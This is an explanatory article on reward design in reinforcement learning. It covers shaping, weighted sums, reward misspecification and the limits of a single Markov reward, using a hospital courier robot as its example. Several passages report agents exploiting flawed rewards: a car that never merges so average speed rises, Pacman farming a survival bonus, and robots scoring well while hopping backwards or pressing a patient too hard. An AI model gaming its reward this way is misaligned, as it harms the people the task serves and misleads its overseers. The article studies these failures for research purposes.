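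The same proof works when the reward has several components. Mannion and colleagues give each component its own potential Φ and show that shaping changes that component of a policy's expected return by −Φ(first state). Every policy's expected return shifts by the same vector, so a policy that dominated another before shaping still does, and the Pareto front consists of the same policies.

If we don't discount the courier's rewards and give the time component a potential of −10 at the start, based on a cautious estimate of the minutes remaining, shaping adds 10 to the time component of each of the three routes.

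| Route | Original return (time, sleep) | Shaped return (time, sleep) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −3) | (6, −3) |
| B | (−9, −1) | (1, −1) |
| C | (−10, 0) | (0, 0) |

Route A is still 6 minutes quicker than C and wakes three more patients. If one patient's sleep is worth k minutes, A is better than C when k is below 2 and worse when k is above 2. No potential can change this, so shaping cannot settle a conflict between speed and sleep.

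Shaping can change which policy a rule selects if the rule depends on the actual size of the components rather than on differences between policies. Suppose the designer picks the route whose worse component is highest. That route is A on the original returns, with a worse component of −4, but C on the shaped returns, with a worse component of 0. A designer who uses such a rule should apply it to the original returns.

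A designer could try to protect the patients through the potential, by having the state record how many people the robot has woken so far and setting a potential of −5 for each. The robot then loses 5 points whenever it wakes someone. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so on route A the robot gets all 15 points back when it delivers the medicine. If the designer doesn't let the robot get the points back, the penalty changes its choice to route C, because it now sets k to at least 5. The penalty is then part of the task, and the designer has to defend it as a judgment about what sleep is worth. The same is true of a penalty for unethical acts.

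Mannion and colleagues tested their result on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine chooses among ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. Each treasure corresponds to one policy on the Pareto front. They trained agents on weighted sums of time and treasure, using 100 different weightings. They compared three versions: no shaping, a good potential, and a deliberately poor potential that drew the submarine away from all the treasures. The good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it down, but all three versions ended with the same two policies, those for the nearest and furthest treasures. Weighted sums could not reach the other eight. When the researchers changed the treasure values so that weighted sums could reach every policy on the front, all three versions found all ten.

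More recently, *PRISM* (2026) combined shaping with a method that exploits the mirror symmetry of simulated robots. It reported hypervolume gains of more than 100% over training on sparse rewards, which arrive only rarely. Hypervolume is roughly the size of the region of outcomes that the learned policies dominate. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from shaping, because the system also used the symmetry method.

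The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Mannion and colleagues cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But there may be many equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach, so a poor potential may lead them to a worse one.

### Does it help in practice?

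Many designers reward subgoals without using a potential. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) studied rewards for checkpoints that the agent can pass only once per episode, in environments without randomness. They counted how many times an algorithm has to update its estimates for all states before it finds a way to the goal. In one small maze, the goal is 8 steps from the start, so the algorithm needs 8 rounds of updates. With rewards at two checkpoints along the way, it needs only 3, the longest distance between one checkpoint and the next.

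The agent still finds the shortest path if every route passes through the same checkpoints in the same order. If there are several possible sets of checkpoints, it may miss the shortest path because it always heads for the nearest checkpoint, which may not be on that path. Tests with Q-learning and several neural network methods showed the same trade-off.

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small Pacman game, with a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. Pacman wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it.

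| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 1,000 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet reward saved a lot of training but made little difference in the end. It is fairly harmless here because Pacman can eat each pellet only once and has to eat all of them to win, so every won game includes the same number of pellet rewards. But Pacman can collect the survival reward repeatedly by dodging the ghost, so it kept dodging, neglected the food, and usually got caught eventually.

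A newer comparison found much smaller benefits. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained agents on nine kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. They kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied the reward. Agents rewarded only at the end, for the number of subgoals achieved, solved 40.4% of problems on average. Rewarding each change in the number of achieved subgoals gave 39.5%, and also subtracting a constant at each step gave 38.6%. Rewarding relative improvement gave only 28.1%.

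Potential-based shaping had the highest average, 41.6%, but it beat the end reward in only five of the nine domains. It helped most with blocks, where the share of solved problems rose from 62.9% to 70.2%. In the Ferry domain, the share fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. With three runs per method, some of these differences may well be noise. Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting, and other algorithms might benefit more.

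Potential-based shaping also often led to much longer solutions. The theorem allows this because, without discounting, the end reward gives short and long solutions the same return. A designer who wants short plans has to penalize length in the task reward, since potential-based shaping can't add a preference that the task reward lacks.

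## What goes wrong when one number must weigh several values?

If the task reward leaves out something the designer cares about, the designer has to add it, and with a single reward that means giving it a weight. The courier robot's three routes show what a weight does. Route A takes 4 minutes and wakes three patients, B takes 9 and wakes one, and C takes 10 and wakes nobody. Suppose the designer keeps the usual reward of −1 per minute and adds a penalty of w for each patient the robot wakes.

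| w | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −9 | −10 | A |
| 1 | −7 | −10 | −10 | A |
| 1.9 | −9.7 | −10.9 | −10 | A |
| 2.1 | −10.3 | −11.1 | −10 | C |
| 5 | −19 | −14 | −10 | C |
| 200 | −604 | −209 | −10 | C |

### A weight is an exchange rate

The penalty doesn't change the robot's route until w passes 2, when the robot switches from route A, which wakes three patients, to route C, which wakes none. Route C takes six minutes longer, so the switch comes at 6/3 = 2 minutes per patient. The weight sets how many extra minutes count the same as waking one patient, even if the designer picked it as a rough signal that waking people is bad. No value of w makes route B the best, which is a known limit of weighted sums.

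Near the threshold, a small error in the weight changes the policy. If the designer thinks a patient's sleep is worth 2.1 minutes but writes 1.9, the robot wakes three people every night. By the designer's own valuation, route A is then only 0.3 minutes worse than route C. If sleep is really worth 10 minutes and the designer writes 1.9, the robot behaves the same way, but the loss is 24 minutes a night.

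Watching the robot doesn't reveal which of these errors the designer has made, or whether the weight is 2.1 or 200. The difference shows only in another building. If the only quiet route there takes 90 minutes longer and spares a single patient, a robot with a weight of 200 will still take it.

The exchange rate can also change while w stays the same. Suppose w is 3, so the robot takes route C, and an engineer then shortens the time step from a minute to 30 seconds but leaves the reward at −1 per step. Waking a patient now counts the same as a delay of a minute and a half, down from three minutes. Route A returns −8 − 9 = −17 and route C returns −20, so the robot goes back to waking three patients.

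### What happens to a value the reward omits

Leaving a value out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm this can do. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, a robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. The person gives the robot a reward that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes that reward.

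Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement.

Suppose the two rewarded attributes start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards the rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the reward is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until the rewarded attributes are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility has then dropped to 14.1, which is less than at the start, but someone who watched only the reward would have seen it rise steadily to 14.1.

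Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it to get more of something in the reward, so the process would not have settled. They point out that this may not be bad, since the proof doesn't establish how low the minimum is or what the person gained in exchange.

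Their main theorem adds a condition under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level must form a bounded set, so that no attribute can grow or fall forever while utility stays above the level. If this holds, then for any incomplete reward and any level of utility, the robot ends up below that level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition fails when utility is the sum of two attributes that always trade one for one, because the robot can convert one into the other indefinitely without changing the person's utility.

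The courier can do only limited damage because it has three routes, and the worst wakes three people. The theorem matters more for something like community well-being, which can keep getting worse for a long time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by changing the reward as the world changes, but this requires someone to notice what is getting worse.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

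The model assumes that the robot optimises its reward completely, which real agents don't do. One proposed safeguard is to limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as agents get better at optimising a flawed reward.

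The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a "true" reward and one or more flawed versions, nine in all. They trained agents on the flawed versions, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

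The flawed rewards contained three kinds of error. A reward with the wrong weights includes the right things but values them wrongly relative to each other. A reward with the wrong concept measures a substitute for what the designer cares about. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
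|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weights | no drop |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weights | sudden drop |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | concept | sudden drop |
| Traffic | monitors speed only near the merge | scope | sudden drop |
| Epidemic | penalises harm to health too little | weights | no drop |
| Epidemic | ignores political cost | concept | sudden drop |
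| Riverraid | counts smooth movement too little | weights | no drop |
| Riverraid | includes a penalty for shooting | concept | no drop |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | concept | drop, but not sudden |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true reward penalises long commutes, while the flawed one increases with average speed. With smaller networks, the self-driving car learned to merge and slowed the traffic slightly. With networks above a certain size, it learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. The many cars already on the motorway then kept their speed, so the average went up, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

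Wrong weights did harm in only one of four cases, compared with four of five for the other errors. Nine hand-made cases are too few to estimate rates. The Riverraid result also depends on the test, because the same wrong weights eventually lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer instead of enlarging its network.

A flawed reward can do harm even if it usually agrees with the true one, so checking for agreement may not catch it. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most cases, including cases where training on the flawed reward did harm. Average speed on the motorway was the only exception. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a policy people had already judged acceptable. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

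The insulin case is more debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the cost to a patient with little money. A doctor might well call the same result a success. The disagreement is again about a weight, in this case how much money a reduction in risk is worth.

### How designers set the weights

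In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. Eight teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error.

Only one of the 10 papers fully specified its reward, its discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Without that length, a reader often can't tell how much a penalty per step counts relative to a penalty per event.

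Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for a reward. Some look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, as when it penalises both a collision and the repair bill. Others compare the returns of a few imagined drives, which requires no training. In one drive the car stays parked, in another it crashes halfway to its destination, and in a third it arrives safely. Here are their estimates for two of the papers, without discounting:

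| Drive | Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) | Isele and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 501 | −10.1 |
| Arrives safely | 1,003 | 0.8 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues reward the car with 1 for each metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, complete collision damage subtracts only 0.00002, the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, but it still collects far more than a parked car. Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse in this way, seven ranked the crash above staying parked.

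Isele and colleagues' reward puts the three drives in the right order, but the order says nothing about how much risk is acceptable. To find that out, let p be the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835.

Under this reward, driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. The trips are about 20 metres long, so this allows a crash every 0.11 km. Lowering the threshold to one crash in 10,000 trips would require a collision penalty of about 18,000 instead of 10.

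The time limit also affects the threshold, and a longer limit makes the car less careful, which few people would expect. A parked car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds until it reaches the limit, which is 20 seconds here. In scenarios where something blocks the car's view, Isele and colleagues allow 60 seconds, so a car that stays parked gets a total of −3. If a safe trip still takes 4 seconds, driving then scores higher than staying parked, even if one trip in three ends in a crash.

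None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one was for a racing game. They consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The designer then has to write down the true penalty separately from the one that helps the car learn.

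They also suggest expressing every outcome in money to avoid tuning the weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, for use in decisions about small risks of death. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are harder to convert.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Trial and error might still work if experts were good at it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 30 reinforcement learning practitioners could design rewards this way. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

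The task takes place in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could.

Even in this simple world, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. According to Booth and colleagues, some of these errors arose because the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the agent adds up the ratings over time.

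Such an error is easy to construct. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. The order is sensible, but if the food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart, an agent that travels between them averages at most about 0.4 per step because it spends so long walking. An agent that stays at the water, drinking and never eating, averages about 0.7.

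The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards, which suited their particular algorithm or settings but did worse with others. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for the same task and found that their ranking under one set of learning conditions was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. This is less surprising when the discount factor changes, since that also changes which policy a reward favours. But they found overfitting to the learning rate and the algorithm too, so a weight that works well in one training run may be poor evidence of the designer's values.

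### Do tools help people find better weights?

Some tools search for situations that would expose a bad weight. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a program that proposes new environments for the designer to check. In experiments where the researchers knew the correct reward, checking these environments led to better rewards than the designer's first attempt, and better rewards than checking environments picked at random or for their difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. A building with a 90-minute detour would expose a bad weight in the courier's reward.

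Another tool scores a reward directly against human judgments. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether such a score helps people tune weights. Someone first compares pairs of recorded episodes and says which is better. The coefficient then measures how well the returns agree with these choices:

score = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

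P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's view. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the ward manager prefers route C to B and B to A. With w = 1, the reward ranks two of the three pairs in the wrong order and ties the third, so the score is about −0.82. With w = 2.2, the robot takes route C, but the reward still ranks A above B, and the score is 0.33. Above 2.5 the score is 1. The designer can compute the score without training anything, and it reveals the error at w = 2.2, which wouldn't show in the robot's behaviour. But weights of 3 and 200 both score 1, so the comparisons have to include cases that the two weights rank differently.

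Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Everyone could see the returns for each pair of episodes and which of the two an expert preferred. Six people also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared to 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The group that saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower.

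The score probably helps, but the evidence is weak. Although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), the groups are tiny. The average and standard error for the group without the score imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more success in that group would have changed the result. Most of the difficulty also remained with the score, since the environment's standard reward succeeds every time. People with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared to 50 without it.

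The researchers also let a program choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the score. On Lunar Lander this gave a success rate of 70%, about the same as for the people who had the score. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the program adjusted the weights using examples of timid driving. It raised the collision penalty from the default 0.5 to 2.4 and cut the reward for overtaking from 0.5 to zero. The resulting cars collided less often and finished further back.

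Other systems leave the whole process to a language model, which writes a reward as code, trains an agent on it, looks at the results and revises the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots. The first attempts can vary widely. In one run, a model wrote eight initial rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients.

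The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. These were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the model. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two methods that ranked above the existing ones. The study advances automated search, but it doesn't test whether the tools help people, because no person was tuning the weights.

Higher scores also did not reliably mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots on whether they completed the task and whether they did so naturally. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program could earn a similar reward for "walking" by hopping while facing backwards.

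In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. People watching videos may miss this kind of error because they can't easily see how hard a robot is pressing. The correlation between the human completion ratings and the benchmark score was only 0.36 for assistive tasks such as this one, compared to 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button.

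## Which goals can no single reward function express?

Better ways of choosing weights only help if some weight produces the behaviour the designer wants. For the courier's route B, none does. Suppose the ward manager would choose B, because the medicine has to arrive within nine minutes and one woken patient is tolerable. With one patient's sleep again worth k minutes, B beats C when

−9 − k > −10, so k < 1,

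and it beats A when

−9 − k > −4 − 3k, so k > 2.5.

No number meets both conditions.

### The shape of the achievable outcomes

Each route can be plotted as a point on a graph, with minutes on one axis and woken patients on the other. If a robot picks between two routes at random, its average results fall on the straight line between their points. A robot that takes route A one night in three and route C on the other nights averages 8 minutes and wakes 1 patient on average. Route B wakes the same number of patients but takes a minute longer, so on averages alone the mixture dominates B.

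The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the points. It is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them, here a triangle. Under a weighted sum, all outcomes along a straight line are equally good, and k sets the line's slope. We can find the best outcome by sliding the line towards less time and fewer woken patients until it is about to leave the triangle. It last touches either a corner or a whole edge. The edge on that side runs from A to C, and B lies behind it. At k = 2 the line runs along this edge, so A and C both total −10, while B totals −11.

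If route B took 7 minutes instead of 9, its point would lie beyond the line from A to C, and any k between 1.5 and 3 would select it. The threshold is 8 minutes. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that, in general, no linear weighting favours solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. This is also why weighted sums found only two of the ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure.

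But the mixture is no substitute for B, because the manager cares about what happens on each night, which the averages don't show. The mixture takes ten minutes on two nights out of three, which is too late for the ward, and on the third night it wakes three people. Route B is never late and never wakes more than one person.

### A more flexible reward does not help

A designer can write a single reward as a weighted sum of component rewards, one for each value, or can assign any number to any action in any state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the second option expresses no additional goals within a large class, the goals that rank all policies according to their expected return on each value. If any scalar Markov reward produces such a ranking in a given environment with a given discount factor, then some weighted sum of the components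 also produces it under the same conditions.

The proof expresses a policy's expected return in terms of how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the counts. Expected time and expected sleep are linear functions of the same counts.

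Now suppose a single reward reproduces a ranking that depends only on time and sleep. Any two policies with the same expected time and sleep must then have the same expected return, even if their counts differ. If a linear function stays constant whenever two other linear functions do, it is a weighted sum of those two plus a constant. The technical part of the proof shows that policies, including random ones, produce a wide enough range of counts for this rule to apply.

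Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem about combining several people's preferences, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, could be described by the expected value of a utility, a number attached to each outcome. He also assumed that if two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good for the group. From these assumptions, he proved that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The same conclusion holds if values such as speed and sleep take the place of the people.

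Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible gamble over them. An agent can face infinitely many courses of events, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles over them. The original theorem can fail under these two conditions together, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof.

### Priorities, worst cases and limits

Many natural rules for handling conflicting values are not weighted sums. Skalse and Abate examine four of them and find that a scalar reward can reproduce each one only in special cases where the conflict disappears.

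A hospital might use a lexicographic ordering, which ranks policies by how few patients they wake and uses time only to break ties. If the hospital only wants the best route, a weighted sum is enough, since any weight k above 2 on patients woken selects C. To rank all the policies, k has to be larger. A mixture of A and C that wakes 1.01 patients on average and takes 7.98 minutes should rank below route B, which wakes fewer, but a weighted sum ranks them that way only if k is above 102. If the mixture wakes 1.001 patients, k has to be above 1,002. The difference can be as small as we like, so no finite k ranks every mixture correctly.

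A maximin rule scores each policy by the value it serves worst. Suppose the courier can serve only one of two wards each night, and each ward has its own component that counts deliveries. Tossing a coin gives each ward half a delivery on average, which is better under maximin than always leaving one ward with nothing. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss scores the same as always serving one ward if the weights are equal, and lower than always serving the ward with the larger weight if they aren't. Skalse and Abate add that under maximin the best choice may depend on which ward has received more so far, whereas a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. A single reward function can express maximin only when one component is never higher than any other, because that component is then always the worst and the others don't matter.

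Satisficing ranks policies by how many values reach an acceptable level. With limits of 9 minutes and 1 patient, route B ranks highest because it meets both, while A and C each meet one. A scalar reward can't reproduce this kind of ranking if some policies meet a threshold and others miss it. As the robot gradually shifts its choices from one route to another, its expected return changes gradually, but the number of thresholds it meets jumps.

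Finally, the hospital might ask for the fastest policy that wakes at most one patient on average, which is the 8-minute mixture of A and C. Only k = 2 makes this mixture optimal, but it also makes route A optimal, and route A breaks the limit every night. A scalar reward works if every policy stays within the limit, if no policy can go below it, or if both components rank all policies in the same order.

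Researchers have built algorithms for several of these rules, but they rely on more than one reward signal or change what the agent maximises.

### Caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate also consider goals with a single value. In their example, a cautious person prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0, although the toss is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. With a square root, the guaranteed reward scores about 2.24 and the toss averages about 1.66.

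Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a designer cannot write a new reward whose return is the square root of the old return. If two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Taking the square root keeps the order but doesn't have this form. The square root of a sum can't be split into separate amounts for each step, because each added unit of reward counts for less when the total is already large.

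"Every conceivable sequence" is a demanding condition, and most sequences never happen in a particular environment. If only one path leads to each state, the state determines what the agent has collected, so a designer can apply any curve to that amount. But the designer then needs to know the environment in detail, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another environment.

Other goals concern what the agent could do. A designer may want the courier never to enter a place it can't leave without help, even if it has no plans to leave. In a known building, the designer can list all such places and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward exists for any such goal in any given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't actually depend on the environment. They consider the list a poor solution because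 reinforcement learning is largely meant for giving agents tasks in places the designer doesn't know.

### Rewarding the right answer

A serious objection to all of this is that a designer can make any deterministic policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for every action the policy takes and −1 for every other action, so an agent that departs from the policy gets a lower total. For the courier, the reward is 0 for turning into route B and −1 for turning into A or C, and the robot then takes B every night.

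If a goal is just a desired deterministic policy, the reward hypothesis is true in environments of any size, and the convex hull is no obstacle. Skalse and Abate prove this in an appendix, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that rewards of +1 and −1 also work.

The drawback is that the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, which leaves the agent little to work out. The reward also contains the manager's conclusion without the reasons for it, so "turn into route B" is no use in another building, where "nine minutes and at most one patient" would still apply.

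Skalse and Abate mainly reply that the reward must also rank imperfect policies sensibly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task. A reward of 0 or −1 only counts departures from the prescribed actions, so a wrong turn past a ward full of sleeping patients counts the same as one unnecessary pause in an empty corridor.

With only three routes, we can work out which values this reward implies. Its ranking depends only on time and sleep, so by Skalse and Abate's theorem it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the two. The weights are +1 per minute and +2 per woken patient. Routes A, B and C then total 10, 11 and 10, each 11 more than −1, 0 and −1. The designer has made B the best route with a reward that ranks policies as if delay and woken patients were good.

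No Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If a random choice among several actions is optimal, then always taking any one of them is also optimal.

For one robot in one building with three known routes, rewarding the right answer is adequate and simpler than the alternatives. The limits of a single reward function matter when the designer wants the agent to work out the answer from the values, or to behave reasonably when it gets the answer wrong.

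### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues look at the problem without assuming a vector reward. They distinguish three kinds of task a designer might have in mind:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- a partial ordering of policies, for example great, good and forbidden ones, with no view about the rest
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty"

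For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. In a hospital version, the courier passes two wards in turn and can take a quiet detour or a noisy shortcut at each. At most one shortcut per night is tolerable, so three policies are acceptable: no shortcut, only the first, and only the second.

Suppose the designer wants three policies to be optimal: taking no shortcut, taking only the first, and taking only the second. Since taking no shortcut and taking only the first must be equally good, the shortcut and the detour at the first ward must be worth the same. The same holds at the second ward. Taking both shortcuts therefore has the same return as taking neither, so the unacceptable policy is optimal too. This happens because a Markov reward for the second ward can't depend on what the robot did at the first.

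A designer can avoid this by letting some acceptable policies score higher than others. With a penalty of 1 per shortcut, the three acceptable policies get returns of 0, −1 and −1, and the bad one gets −2. But the robot then never takes a shortcut, even though the designer would have accepted one shortcut.

This remedy fails if the robot must take exactly one shortcut, perhaps because it has to collect a key from one of two desks but not both. The returns of the two acceptable policies then have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. For a similar reason, no single reward function can express the goal "always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is" in a grid.

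Such cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express. Random sets are a crude stand-in for what designers want, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

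Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with the policies that differ from it in a single action, and looks for rewards that separate them. The algorithm requires a complete model of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for a designer who is unsure about the environment.

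A vector reward can express more goals than a scalar one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum for each component and calls a policy acceptable if it meets all of them. In the key example, suppose the robot alternates between the two desks forever, with γ = 0.9, and gets +1 on the first component and −1 on the second each time it takes a key. The discounted total on the first component is 0 if it never takes a key, about 4.7 or 5.3 if it always takes one at just one of the desks, and 10 if it takes one at both. The totals on the second component are the negatives of these, so minimums of 2 and −8 require the first total to be at least 2 and at most 8. This accepts the two policies that take keys at just one desk and rejects the other two. A single minimum can't express both limits.

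Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The reward needs at most one component per unacceptable policy. A single component with a minimum is enough only if the convex hull of the acceptable policies' counts doesn't overlap with that of the unacceptable ones. The method has the same weakness as the 0 and −1 reward, since the designer has to say in advance which policies are acceptable.

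### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. The designer compares gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four in their theory of expected utility. Most of the conflicts below are variations on the courier example.

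- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. A ward manager who can't say whether three woken patients are worse than a six-minute delay, and doesn't think they are equally bad either, breaks this condition.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose a hospital compares routes by how many values favour each. Speed ranks three routes X, Y, Z, quietness ranks them Y, Z, X, and battery use ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each time by two values to one.
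- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. With a limit of one woken patient on average, route C is acceptable and A is not, so C is better. But if each is mixed with C, so that C makes up the other two thirds, the mixture that contains A respects the limit and is faster than C alone. The preference has reversed.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be a 4-minute delivery that wakes nobody, Y a 10-minute delivery that wakes nobody, and Z a 4-minute delivery that wakes someone. If sleep has absolute priority, any chance of Z makes the mixture worse than Y, and without that chance it is better. There is no break-even point.
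- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor, which may depend on that step but not on the futures. Suppose fairness requires the robot to serve the ward that it neglected last night. Which ward should come next then depends on what came before, so adding a different first step can reverse the preference.

The theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result by a different route. They add to the first four conditions a requirement that the past should never change which of two futures is better. This leads to two numbers for each step, a reward r and a positive multiplier m:

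value of a history = r + m × value of the rest of the history.

For example, if the courier's cooling box fails, that step might have a multiplier of 0.5, so that a later delivery normally worth 10 is worth 5. An undiscounted sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, needs a stricter condition. Roughly, the designer must be able to judge each part of a history separately and add up the results.

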